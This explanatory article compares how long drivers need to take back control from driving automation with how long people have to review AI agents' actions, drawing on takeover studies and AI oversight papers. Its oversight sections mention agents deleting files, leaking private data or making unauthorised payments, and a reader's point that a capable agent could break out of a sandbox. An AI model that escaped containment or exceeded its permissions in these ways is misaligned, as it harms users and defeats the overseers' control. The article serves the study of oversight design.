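# Takeover time in driving automation and review time in AI oversight

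## What is being compared when driving is set beside AI oversight?

Driving automation is technology that does part or all of the work of driving a car for long stretches. AI oversight means supervising an artificial intelligence system so that someone can catch and correct its mistakes. In both, a machine does the task, usually well, and a person has to step in when it does not. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that job for decades, and writers on AI now borrow from their work. How well this work applies to AI oversight depends a good deal on how much time the person has. A driver may have a few seconds to act, while someone checking an AI system's output can often take minutes or days.

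A driver may be on a motorway in a car that is keeping its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. At an exit where the lane markings are worn, the car begins to follow the wrong line towards the barrier without sounding an alert. The driver has to notice the drift, realise that the car will not correct it, and turn the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States warns that partially automated cars can abruptly drift out of their lane in this way, and that drivers' attention tends to wane as they use the automation.

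Now suppose an engineer's firm uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The agent has rewritten part of the firm's billing software and submitted the change for her approval. Automated tests run on the change, and it affects no customers until she approves it, so she can read it later, ask a colleague or send it back. If she approves a bad change, the firm can restore the old version. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes safeguards of this kind, including releasing new code to one percent of users first. Programmers built these safeguards to catch human mistakes, long before agents wrote code.

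### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, publishes the usual vocabulary for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The taxonomy excludes lane keeping assistance that only briefly nudges the car back into its lane. The motorway driver above is therefore using lane centring, which steers continuously, and adaptive cruise control, which manages speed.

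At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in unprompted. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, so drivers may do something else but must take over when the car prompts them to. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*, and describes Level 3 as the system driving while the person stays available to take over on request.

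The difference that matters here is the takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. The international counterpart of the SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, expects a Level 3 car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one of its examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car slows down but keeps driving while the person gets ready. If nobody responds for too long, the car may stop in its lane. A Level 3 car usually alerts the driver to a problem in this way, though the driver should react to some problems, such as a burst tyre, without waiting for a signal.

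Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 car has no duty to warn of a problem, and that the driver supervising it is supposed to notice the problem and intervene. Many Level 2 cars do sound alerts, and some brake to a halt if the driver stops showing signs of attention. But those alerts concern the driver's attention, and a car that has misread the lane markings may have no internal sign of the error.

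The levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how well a car drives. Koopman points out that a car could cross a continent without a single intervention and still be Level 2 if its maker intends a human supervisor to be responsible. Under the SAE definitions, a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver.

### Three ways to oversee an AI system

A person can approve an AI system's action before it takes effect, watch the system while it runs, or check its work afterwards. Approval usually happens at an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person to say yes. Policy writers often call this "human in the loop" and use "human on the loop" when a person watches and can interrupt, though they use both terms loosely.

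Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight differently in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They treat approval points as part of real-time monitoring and add a practice called steering, in which the user sets an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. Steering matters for time because whoever sets the permissions decides which actions will wait for a person.

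Watching an agent is the closest match to Level 2 driving, because the system keeps acting and the overseer must spot the bad step among many ordinary ones. An approval gate looks more like Level 3, where the system prompts a person to respond. But a Level 3 car is still moving at motorway speed when it prompts the driver, so a failure to respond is dangerous. An agent at a gate does not take the action unless the reviewer responds.

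Checking an AI's work afterwards has no close counterpart in driving, and it can be slow even when the task was small. Passi and Singh cite an experiment with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read it.

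### Time available and time required

One measure covers both the car and the agent. Time available runs from the moment a person could first detect a problem to the moment after which nobody can prevent its harm. Time required is what the person needs in order to respond:

time required = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

Oversight needs time available to be greater than time required. Where it is not, the person is present but cannot help.

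At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so a stationary obstacle that comes into view at 150 metres is five seconds away. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 64 metres. If braking is the only way to avoid a crash, the driver must be braking hard within about the first 86 metres, which leaves a little under three of the five seconds to respond.

Takeover research splits the same interval slightly differently. The time budget runs from the takeover request or critical event to the point the automation cannot handle, such as the collision itself. Takeover time runs from the same start to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. In experiments it averages a few seconds but varies widely. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, treat takeover time as the minimum a sufficient budget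 must cover. They propose adding a takeover buffer, the part of the budget left once the driver has taken over. In the example, the braking has to fit within this buffer.

In AI oversight, the equivalent of the time budget is the review window, the time in which a person can still stop, change or undo an output or action before it does harm. Its length depends heavily on how the oversight is arranged.

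| Arrangement | Who must notice | What the system does meanwhile | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driving | The driver, unprompted | Keeps driving | At the last moment when steering or braking still avoids the crash |
| Level 3 driving | Usually the car, which then asks the driver | Keeps driving for at least several seconds | At the same point, unless the car can stop itself safely |
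| Approving beforehand | The reviewer, when asked | Waits | Some time after a yes, once nobody can undo the effects |
| Watching | The overseer, unprompted | Keeps acting | When the agent takes a harmful step that nobody can reverse |
| Checking afterwards | The reviewer, on looking | Has finished | Possibly before the check begins |

The time required varies just as much, and most of the variation is probably in understanding. The four parts of the sum resemble the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American military strategist John Boyd. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) argues that models of machine autonomy focus on deciding and acting and neglect orienting, where Boyd placed almost all of the complexity. Driving supports this view. According to Koopman, a person's response time can be a fraction of a second at best, but tens of seconds when a situation requires thought.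 He compares this with an automated drive, which can go from fine to fatal in "a handful or two of seconds". A driver who has stopped paying attention may need more time to understand the situation than is available.

A person with enough time can still fail by looking at the wrong thing. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the agent's work passed. The team was not short of time, and spending more of it on the output file would not have revealed the fault. They found it only when they went back over how the agent had reached its answer.

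Passi and Singh conclude that timely intervention also depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it. A driver can normally see what the car is doing through the windscreen and control it with the steering wheel, while an engineer reviewing an AI agent's work may have only the agent's own summary and an "approve" button.

### Can AI outputs wait?

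One position holds that the driver's problem of having only seconds to respond mostly does not carry over to AI oversight, because AI outputs can wait. Understanding AI makes this case most directly. Organisations already split high-stakes decisions, such as those about factory blueprints, legal motions and clinical studies, into a proposal, a review and then execution. The people who sign off are rarely in a hurry, because a bad decision, unlike an extra meeting, can end their careers. Physical constraints also almost always limit the speed of execution. If an AI system designs a perfect factory in five minutes, the building will still take months or years, so a week or even a month of review hardly changes the opening date.

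The essay responds to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who feared that competition would force firms to cut back on costly human checking. It argues that banks, hospitals and drug companies could already move faster by dropping oversight, but do not because the penalties for a serious mistake outweigh the gain.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), supports the position in more general terms. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also argue that safety rules already slow the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading is thought to have played a part. New curbs introduced afterwards, such as circuit breakers,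 halted trading when prices moved too sharply. The example supports their argument but also counts against it, since people got time to think only because someone built a pause into a system that was too fast for them.

The opposing position is that volume, fast action and automatic pipelines again leave people only seconds to respond, as in driving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that people who face one approval prompt after another stop reading closely. They also argue that having an overseer does not prove that oversight is reliable. Passi and Singh describe a mismatch between system speed and human attention, in which a small early error can compound while the agent works, and a person who learns of it only at the end may be able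 to salvage little. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* goes further and says that the speed, scale and complexity of many autonomous systems leave no time to challenge them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* also says that real-time supervisory control is often infeasible.

Neither side has settled the question by measurement. The Understanding AI essay argues from how careful institutions behave, and its best examples end in physical construction. Much of what agents do ends in software, where an action can be carried out as quickly as it is proposed. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments, but theirs is a position paper. The scientists in Passi and Singh's laboratory mostly examined agents' runs after they had finished, which is better evidence about the work of checking than about keeping up with a live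 agent.

The two camps are also closer than they look, since even Lee, who defends patient review, gave up on approving each step an agent takes. While testing Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, he often could not tell what a command was for or why the agent was trying to run it. He tired of the approval prompts and gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands. His remedy was to confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and review only the finished work. One reader objected that this fails once an agent is capable enough to break out. Lee and his opponents still disagree about whether the decisions that matter can be gathered into a few proposals that won't change while somebody reads them.

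## How long do drivers need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers take two to three seconds on average to make their first deliberate steering or braking input after a takeover request or a sudden hazard. Some take far longer, and when nothing is urgent, a few take more than twenty seconds. A driver who has started to steer may still not know how fast the cars alongside are moving. Takeover time therefore depends on the driver, the situation and what counts as the end of the takeover.

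### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver in a Level 3 car is reading on a phone when a chime sounds. The driver has to recognise the chime as a takeover request, look up at the road, put the phone down, and get hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. The driver also has to work out what the problem is and choose whether to brake, steer or hold the lane. The driver then makes a first deliberate input and, some time later, has the car under steady control. These steps overlap, since hands can reach the wheel before the driver has decided what to do. At Level 2 there may be no chime, in which case the driver must first notice the problem unaided.

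Experimenters time drivers' responses to different endpoints. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four measures: the time until the driver's gaze reacts, until the eyes are on the road, until the hands are on the wheel, and until the driver intervenes. The last of these is takeover time.

Researchers don't agree on when takeover time ends. An international standard measures takeover time up to the start of manual driving, but Liang and colleagues report that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some stop timing at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, commonly defined as two degrees of steering or a brake pedal pressed to 10 percent, though some teams use different thresholds or count any input.

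*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists experiments and the point at which each one stopped timing. A few of them show how much the choice of endpoint matters.

| Where the clock stops | Situation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | Simulator, driver reading a magazine, nothing urgent | 1.3 to 1.4 s |
| Hands on the wheel | The same experiment | 5.7 to 7.8 s |
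| First change of direction | Simulator, gust of wind pushes the car out of its lane | 1.27 s, or 1.45 s with a film playing |
| First steering or braking | Simulator, driver playing a quiz on a phone, stopped vehicle ahead | 3.5 s |
| Requested action complete | Simulator, then a Tesla on the road, nothing urgent | 4.56 s, then 3.08 s (medians) |

The magazine readers looked up within a second and a half but needed at least four more seconds to put their hands on the wheel. They had little reason to hurry, because the road was empty and their lane only split in two. The quiz players had to steer around a stopped vehicle or brake for it, and on average they did so before the magazine readers touched the wheel. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the measures used in Level 3 research and found no standard set, which they argue makes results hard to combine.

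Researchers have also tried to find out which stage takes the most time. In a separate experiment, Zhang and her co-workers found that moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the signal, especially when the arms had far to go. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly changed between traffic situations. These findings are compatible, since the time for the physical part probably depends on what the driver was holding, and the time the driver then spends choosing what to do depends on the traffic.

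An experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, supports this reading. Drivers with no other task took about 2.5 seconds to respond in light traffic and about 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation changed these times by less than 0.4 seconds. It took a little of the drivers' attention, but they had to look for a gap between other cars with or without it.

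### What 129 experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which combines the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They included only studies in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and a single signal or event prompted the takeover. The results may not carry over to Level 2 cars that require a hand on the wheel. Nearly all the studies used a simulator, and only five used a real car.

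These studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers varied more, since these are group averages. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the participants used some of it. Near the short end, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

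In the earlier example of a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead, the driver had to be braking hard after a little under three seconds. A takeover time of 2.72 seconds would meet that deadline with about 0.14 seconds to spare. Drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent, and the average in high-urgency conditions was 2.25 seconds, which would leave about 0.6 seconds. But takeover time is often measured only up to a light press of the brake, and the driver still needs time to press harder.

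Average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Level 3 experiments allow longer time budgets, pose less urgent problems and more often have the driver holding a device. Those differences do not seem to explain the whole gap, since a statistical model that adjusted for urgency, handheld devices and several other factors still predicted 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 at Level 3. Level 2 drivers are also supposed to be watching the road already, which would shorten the first stages of a takeover.

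The averages do not establish that Level 2 drivers reliably respond in about two seconds. Only 34 of the 520 came from conditions without a takeover request, so there is little data on situations such as a car drifting towards a motorway barrier without alerting the driver. Studies also usually left out participants who never reacted, which makes the averages too low.

#### What makes a takeover longer or shorter

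The most useful results come from comparisons within a study, where the experimenter changed one thing and held the rest constant. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences across studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large time budget against a small one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
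| Reading or watching something not held in the hands | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Takeover request against none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover against the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed against awake and alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Sound or vibration against a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
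| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic against none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the Finnish traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver was careful rather than slow. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues, drivers took 4.3 seconds on average in an emergency with a two-second warning. With 30-second warnings, they took 8.7 seconds before they had experienced the emergency and 6.8 seconds afterwards.

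Drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover, so the average times may be too short for ordinary car owners. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and repeated takeovers tend to lower the average. An owner whose car rarely fails is more like a participant in the first trial than in later ones. The owner also isn't expecting a takeover, while participants usually have some idea that one is coming.

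Comparing takeover times between different studies can be misleading. Within studies, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds faster when they received a takeover request. Across all 520 averages, however, takeovers were slower in conditions with a request (2.75 seconds) than in those without one (2.40 seconds). This is probably because experimenters mostly provide requests at Level 3, where drivers are more often busy with something else and have longer to respond.

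Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although six studies compared groups of clearly different ages, in one case averaging 20 and 70 years. Older people react more slowly in simple tasks, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that did find a difference. After reading, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds to take over and older drivers took 4.33 seconds.

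In a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, takeover times were about 65 percent shorter with alerts and about 15 percent shorter with displays projected in the driver's line of sight. They were 1.8 percent longer for each extra second of time budget and 14.2 percent longer for each extra lane. The result for alerts agrees with the earlier ones, as does the direction of the time-budget effect.

The meta-analyses disagree about traffic and urgency. In the later one, takeover times were about 11 percent shorter for each step up in traffic volume and about 37 percent longer for urgent requests. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. The later analysis attributes the traffic result to drivers being more alert on busy roads, which is plausible. But that result comes from regression across studies, and experiments with heavy traffic may differ from the others in many other ways. The earlier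 meta-analysis's comparisons within studies are probably a better guide to the effect of traffic, though there were few of them. The results for urgency may differ partly because the two teams defined an urgent request differently.

The later analysis also found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Short times tend to occur in emergencies, so a short time does not necessarily mean that the driver took over well.

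### Takeovers without time pressure

Most early experiments put an obstacle in front of the car, but drivers may also have to take over when there is no crash to avoid, such as when a motorway exit is coming up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this case in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph with the automation on, while either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car prompted them to take control or hand it back.

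Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the full range of times, because a limit based on the mean or median will not suit everyone.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) then compared the simulator results with results from a real road. Twelve drivers drove a Tesla Model S on two English motorways with Autopilot engaged, and an iPad beside the instruments showed the same requests as in the simulator. The median time to resume control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. The slowest takeover lasted 15.4 seconds on the road and 25.75 in the simulator, although neither group had a distracting task.

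Real traffic may well encourage people to act sooner, but this comparison cannot show that it does, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a central touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extended driver training for insurance purposes, and a safety driver sat beside them. In both groups, takeover time was measured until the driver completed the requested action, which takes longer than first touching the brake.

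Eriksson and colleagues told participants to obey a request to take control only when they felt it was safe. Someone who waited 25 seconds may have been watching another car, or may not have been paying attention, and we cannot tell which from the time alone. The longest times therefore show how long some people take when nobody has told them to hurry, but do not prove that any driver needs that long. A car that hands over control after a fixed seven seconds would still do so before those slower drivers were ready.

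### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a minimum but no obvious maximum. Nobody can respond in a tenth of a second, but a driver who is engrossed in a newspaper or unsure what the signal means can take many times the average. The distribution is therefore right-skewed, with most drivers bunched at the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. The few slow drivers pull the mean above the median, the time by which half of drivers have responded.

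Zhang and colleagues had to put a number on this gap. Ten of their studies reported only medians, so they looked at 14 studies that gave both figures and found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. Eriksson and colleagues treated their own times as log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. If the 1.12 ratio holds for a typical log-normal group, the rest of the distribution follows:

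mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48

time that 95 percent of drivers stay within = median × exp(1.645σ) ≈ 2 × mean

Here σ measures the spread of the logarithms. For a group with a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median would be about 2.4 seconds. One driver in twenty would need more than about 5.3 seconds, and one in a hundred more than about 7.4. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a time budget equal to the mean would be too short for roughly four drivers in ten.

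Takeover times also vary more when the average is longer. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely times vary. Under the same rough calculation, raising the average from two seconds to four would raise the time that one driver in twenty exceeds from about 3.9 seconds to about 7.9, so a distraction that delays the average driver by two seconds may delay a slow driver by four.

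The link is strong but not perfect, so knowing the mean is not enough. Belderbos reported in 2015 on drivers who had ten seconds of warning. The average takeover time was 5.86 seconds in one condition and 5.87 in another, but the standard deviations were 1.57 and 4.01 seconds. If both sets of times were log-normal, about 1.5 percent of drivers would miss a ten-second deadline in the first condition and about 12 percent in the second.

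A time budget must therefore be long enough for slow drivers, but they are the drivers we can learn least about from experiments. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, too few to learn much about the slowest 1% of drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from even rarer cases, such as a sleeping driver, and they say that their analysis cannot support a general rule on how long a safe time budget is. They recommend that researchers publish the time of every takeover so that others can study the whole distribution.

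### Who were the drivers who responded in under a second?

Reported takeover times from real roads can be much shorter than those from simulators. California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report when the automation disengages, and Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017. According to a summary by Liang and colleagues, the data cover 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the simulator studies.

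The people at the wheel were test drivers. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the reports from September 2014 to November 2015, the first part of this period. The companies deliberately recruited people who were not software specialists, so in that respect they resembled ordinary motorists. But the drivers went through rigorous training, which at Google included a rain simulator and other test hazards. They stayed constantly alert, and the companies told them to take over whenever they felt it was necessary.

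The two companies with usable reaction times recorded almost the same average for system failures, 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz. But the Mercedes-Benz cars left automated mode 980 times per 1,000 miles and the Google cars only about 1.1 times, so frequent practice can't fully explain these reaction times. Training and constant attention to the road probably matter more. Both averages are close to the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study found for ordinary braking in test vehicles.

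The reaction times also left out the time needed to notice a problem without an alert, because the Californian rule started timing when the car alerted the driver to a failure. Of the 652 system failures with a reaction time, 639 happened on streets and 13 on highways or motorways. The times still varied widely. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, which was larger than the average. Since reaction times can't be negative, this suggests a long tail of slow responses.

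Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, and they suggest that drivers were coming to trust the system. If they are right, even trained staff become slower as the automation improves. Owners would have less training and no employer requiring them to watch the road. The Californian figures are best read as showing how quickly a prepared and attentive person can react.

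### When does the driver understand the situation?

All these figures measure the time until the driver acts. Takeover time ends at the first input, which a driver can make before fully understanding the situation. A reviewer at an approval gate can likewise click "yes" before working out what an agent is about to do.

Favaro and colleagues tested how drivers perform after their first input. They put 40 people in a simulator whose automation switched off as the car entered an S-shaped curve, with a sound and an icon as warnings. The drivers had to take over and stay in their lane. In 69 percent of cases they left it unintentionally, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The average maximum drift from the centre of the lane was 3 feet (0.9 metres) at 55 mph and 6.5 feet (2 metres) at 65 mph.

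The participants were also unsure about what they had seen and done. Half of them reported not seeing the icon on the central screen. Seventy-eight percent first responded by steering and accelerating, and about a third of those people later remembered braking. Taking over on a curve is hard, and the team call their results preliminary because the sample was small. But a measure of takeover time that stopped at the first movement of the wheel would have missed almost everything that went wrong.

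Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around the car, what it means and what is likely to come next. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how quickly people build it up from nothing. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

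Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The speed result is more worrying, because a driver changing lanes needs to know how fast the other cars are closing as well as where they are. The participants were sitting at a monitor with nothing to steer, and a real driver does not start from nothing after every glance away. Even so, these durations are several times longer than the average takeover, which suggests that many drivers in the takeover experiments began to steer or brake with an incomplete picture of the traffic.

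Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control. In a simulator experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, the automation switched off without an advance request to take over, and drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. Their steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle. That is more than ten times the 2.72-second average, but much of the difference is because steady steering is a later stage of the takeover and the drivers received no advance request.

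*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) found much less disturbance on a real road. Twenty people drove through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car that seemed to drive itself but was secretly controlled by a person, a set-up known as the "Wizard of Oz" method. The drivers took over more quickly as they gained experience. Automation had almost no after-effect on their manual driving, even though most of them did other things to some extent while it was on. The takeovers were not urgent and the traffic was congested, so the drivers probably had more time to look around before a mistake became dangerous than they would have at motorway speed.

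## Does giving drivers more time make takeovers safer?

Experiments, mostly in simulators, suggest that more time makes takeovers safer up to about ten seconds. Drivers use some of the extra time to get ready and have most of it left for braking or changing lanes. Researchers disagree about how many seconds are enough. Some also argue that drivers can have too much time, but there is much less evidence for that.

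### The seconds after the driver takes over

The time budget has two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

When the driver first steers or brakes, the car is still heading for the obstacle at nearly full speed, and the driver has to avoid it in the time left, called the buffer. Earlier researchers usually calculated the buffer after a takeover to judge whether the time budget had been long enough. Liang and colleagues want designers to choose the buffer in advance and add it to the predicted takeover time.

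Physics sets a minimum for the buffer. A car travelling at speed v and braking steadily at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so a driver whose only option is to brake needs:

takeover buffer ≥ v ÷ 2a

| Speed | Buffer needed with hard braking (7 m/s²) | Buffer needed with moderate braking (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 1.4 s | 3.3 s |
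| 100 km/h | 2.0 s | 4.6 s |
| 120 km/h | 2.4 s | 5.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.6 s | 6.0 s |

A driver at 120 km/h with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore needs a time budget of at least 5.1 seconds to stop by braking hard, and 8.3 seconds to stop without alarming the driver behind. In the second case, the buffer is about twice as long as the takeover time. A driver who changes lanes instead may not need to brake much, but must first find a gap in traffic.

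Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, further divide the buffer into a "safety buffer", which lasts from the driver's first input until the evasive manoeuvre is complete, and a "comfort buffer", which is any time left after that. They cite a study that treated a comfort buffer of less than 0.9 seconds as insufficient.

### Five seconds against seven

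Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, usually citing *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013). In that experiment, 32 BMW employees sat in a moving simulator, travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They searched for shapes on a screen while the car drove, after being told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. Then the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in their own lane. The car sounded a takeover request at that moment, when half of the drivers were five seconds from the crash and half were seven. The middle lane was free, so drivers could either stop or steer round the crash.

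The team analysed 28 of these drivers, because the other four had noticed the crash scene early. They also tested a comparison group who drove the same road manually without an alert. The table combines the team's results with the average takeover times that Liang and colleagues list for the experiment. The distances and the braking rates needed follow from the speed.

| | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
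|---|---|---|
| Distance to the crash at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Takeover buffer | 2.9 s, or 97 m | 4.1 s, or 137 m |
| Steady braking needed to stop in that distance | 5.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with two more seconds took 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them 1.2 seconds more than the other group to avoid a collision. An average driver could have stopped in time with either budget, but would have had to brake much harder with the shorter one. To stop in time, drivers with a five-second budget had to start braking hard within about 2.6 seconds. Those who steered began after 2.27 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.66), so some of the slower ones probably started steering when it was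 too late to stop by braking alone.

The five-second group also made worse decisions. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given seven seconds steered round the crash more often, but most drivers in both groups braked. Gold and colleagues interpret steering as a sign that drivers had time to decide, and braking as a way to gain time. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

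The experiment gives stronger evidence that five seconds is too short than that seven is enough. Peak acceleration, a measure of how violently the drivers braked and swerved, did not differ significantly between the two groups using automation. Both had far higher peak acceleration than the manual drivers. Manual drivers with a five-second budget responded after about 1.2 seconds, leaving 3.8 seconds to manoeuvre. Drivers using automation with a seven-second budget had 4.1 seconds left, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. The manual group with five seconds had only five people, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the team's view that two extra seconds do not fully make up for not having watched the road.

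Other studies also found that drivers keep most of any extra time as a buffer. A review cited in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) found that takeover time rose by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget, leaving 0.73 seconds for the buffer. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, as Zhang and colleagues report it, found average takeover times of 2.05 seconds with a four-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second one, so drivers used about one of the three extra seconds and kept the other two.

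### How many seconds are enough?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025 to find out how long a budget should be. The eleven studies they tabulated as examples recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer (the recommended budget minus the takeover time) averaged 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times as long as the takeover time.

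The six-second average depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. A team that compares four seconds with seven and finds seven better has not learned whether nine would be better still. One study, which tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15, raises the average from about 5.3 seconds to six.

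Researchers disagree about whether a seven-second budget is long enough. One earlier review concluded that anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that ten seconds is adequate. Liang and colleagues note that the drivers in Gold's study had poor situation awareness with seven seconds, and that Eriksson and Stanton doubted whether seven would satisfy most drivers on real roads. But one of the tabulated studies tested budgets of two, five and eight seconds and recommended five.

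Speed explains part of this disagreement. The study that recommended five seconds used a speed of 72 km/h, at which hard braking needs a buffer of only 1.4 seconds. Another team cited in the review judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Some count collisions, while others measure smoothness or ask drivers how they felt. Even a measure that sounds objective, such as distance from an obstacle, can mislead, because a driver can increase that distance by braking so abruptly that the car behind has trouble stopping.

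Traffic density also affects takeovers. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 people drove a simulated motorway at 100 km/h and received a takeover request seven seconds before a collision scene. Each person went through nine takeovers, with up to 20 vehicles per kilometre and memory tasks of varying difficulty. In denser traffic, they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less satisfied with the same seven seconds. The memory tasks had weaker effects and did not significantly change how hard people braked or steered.

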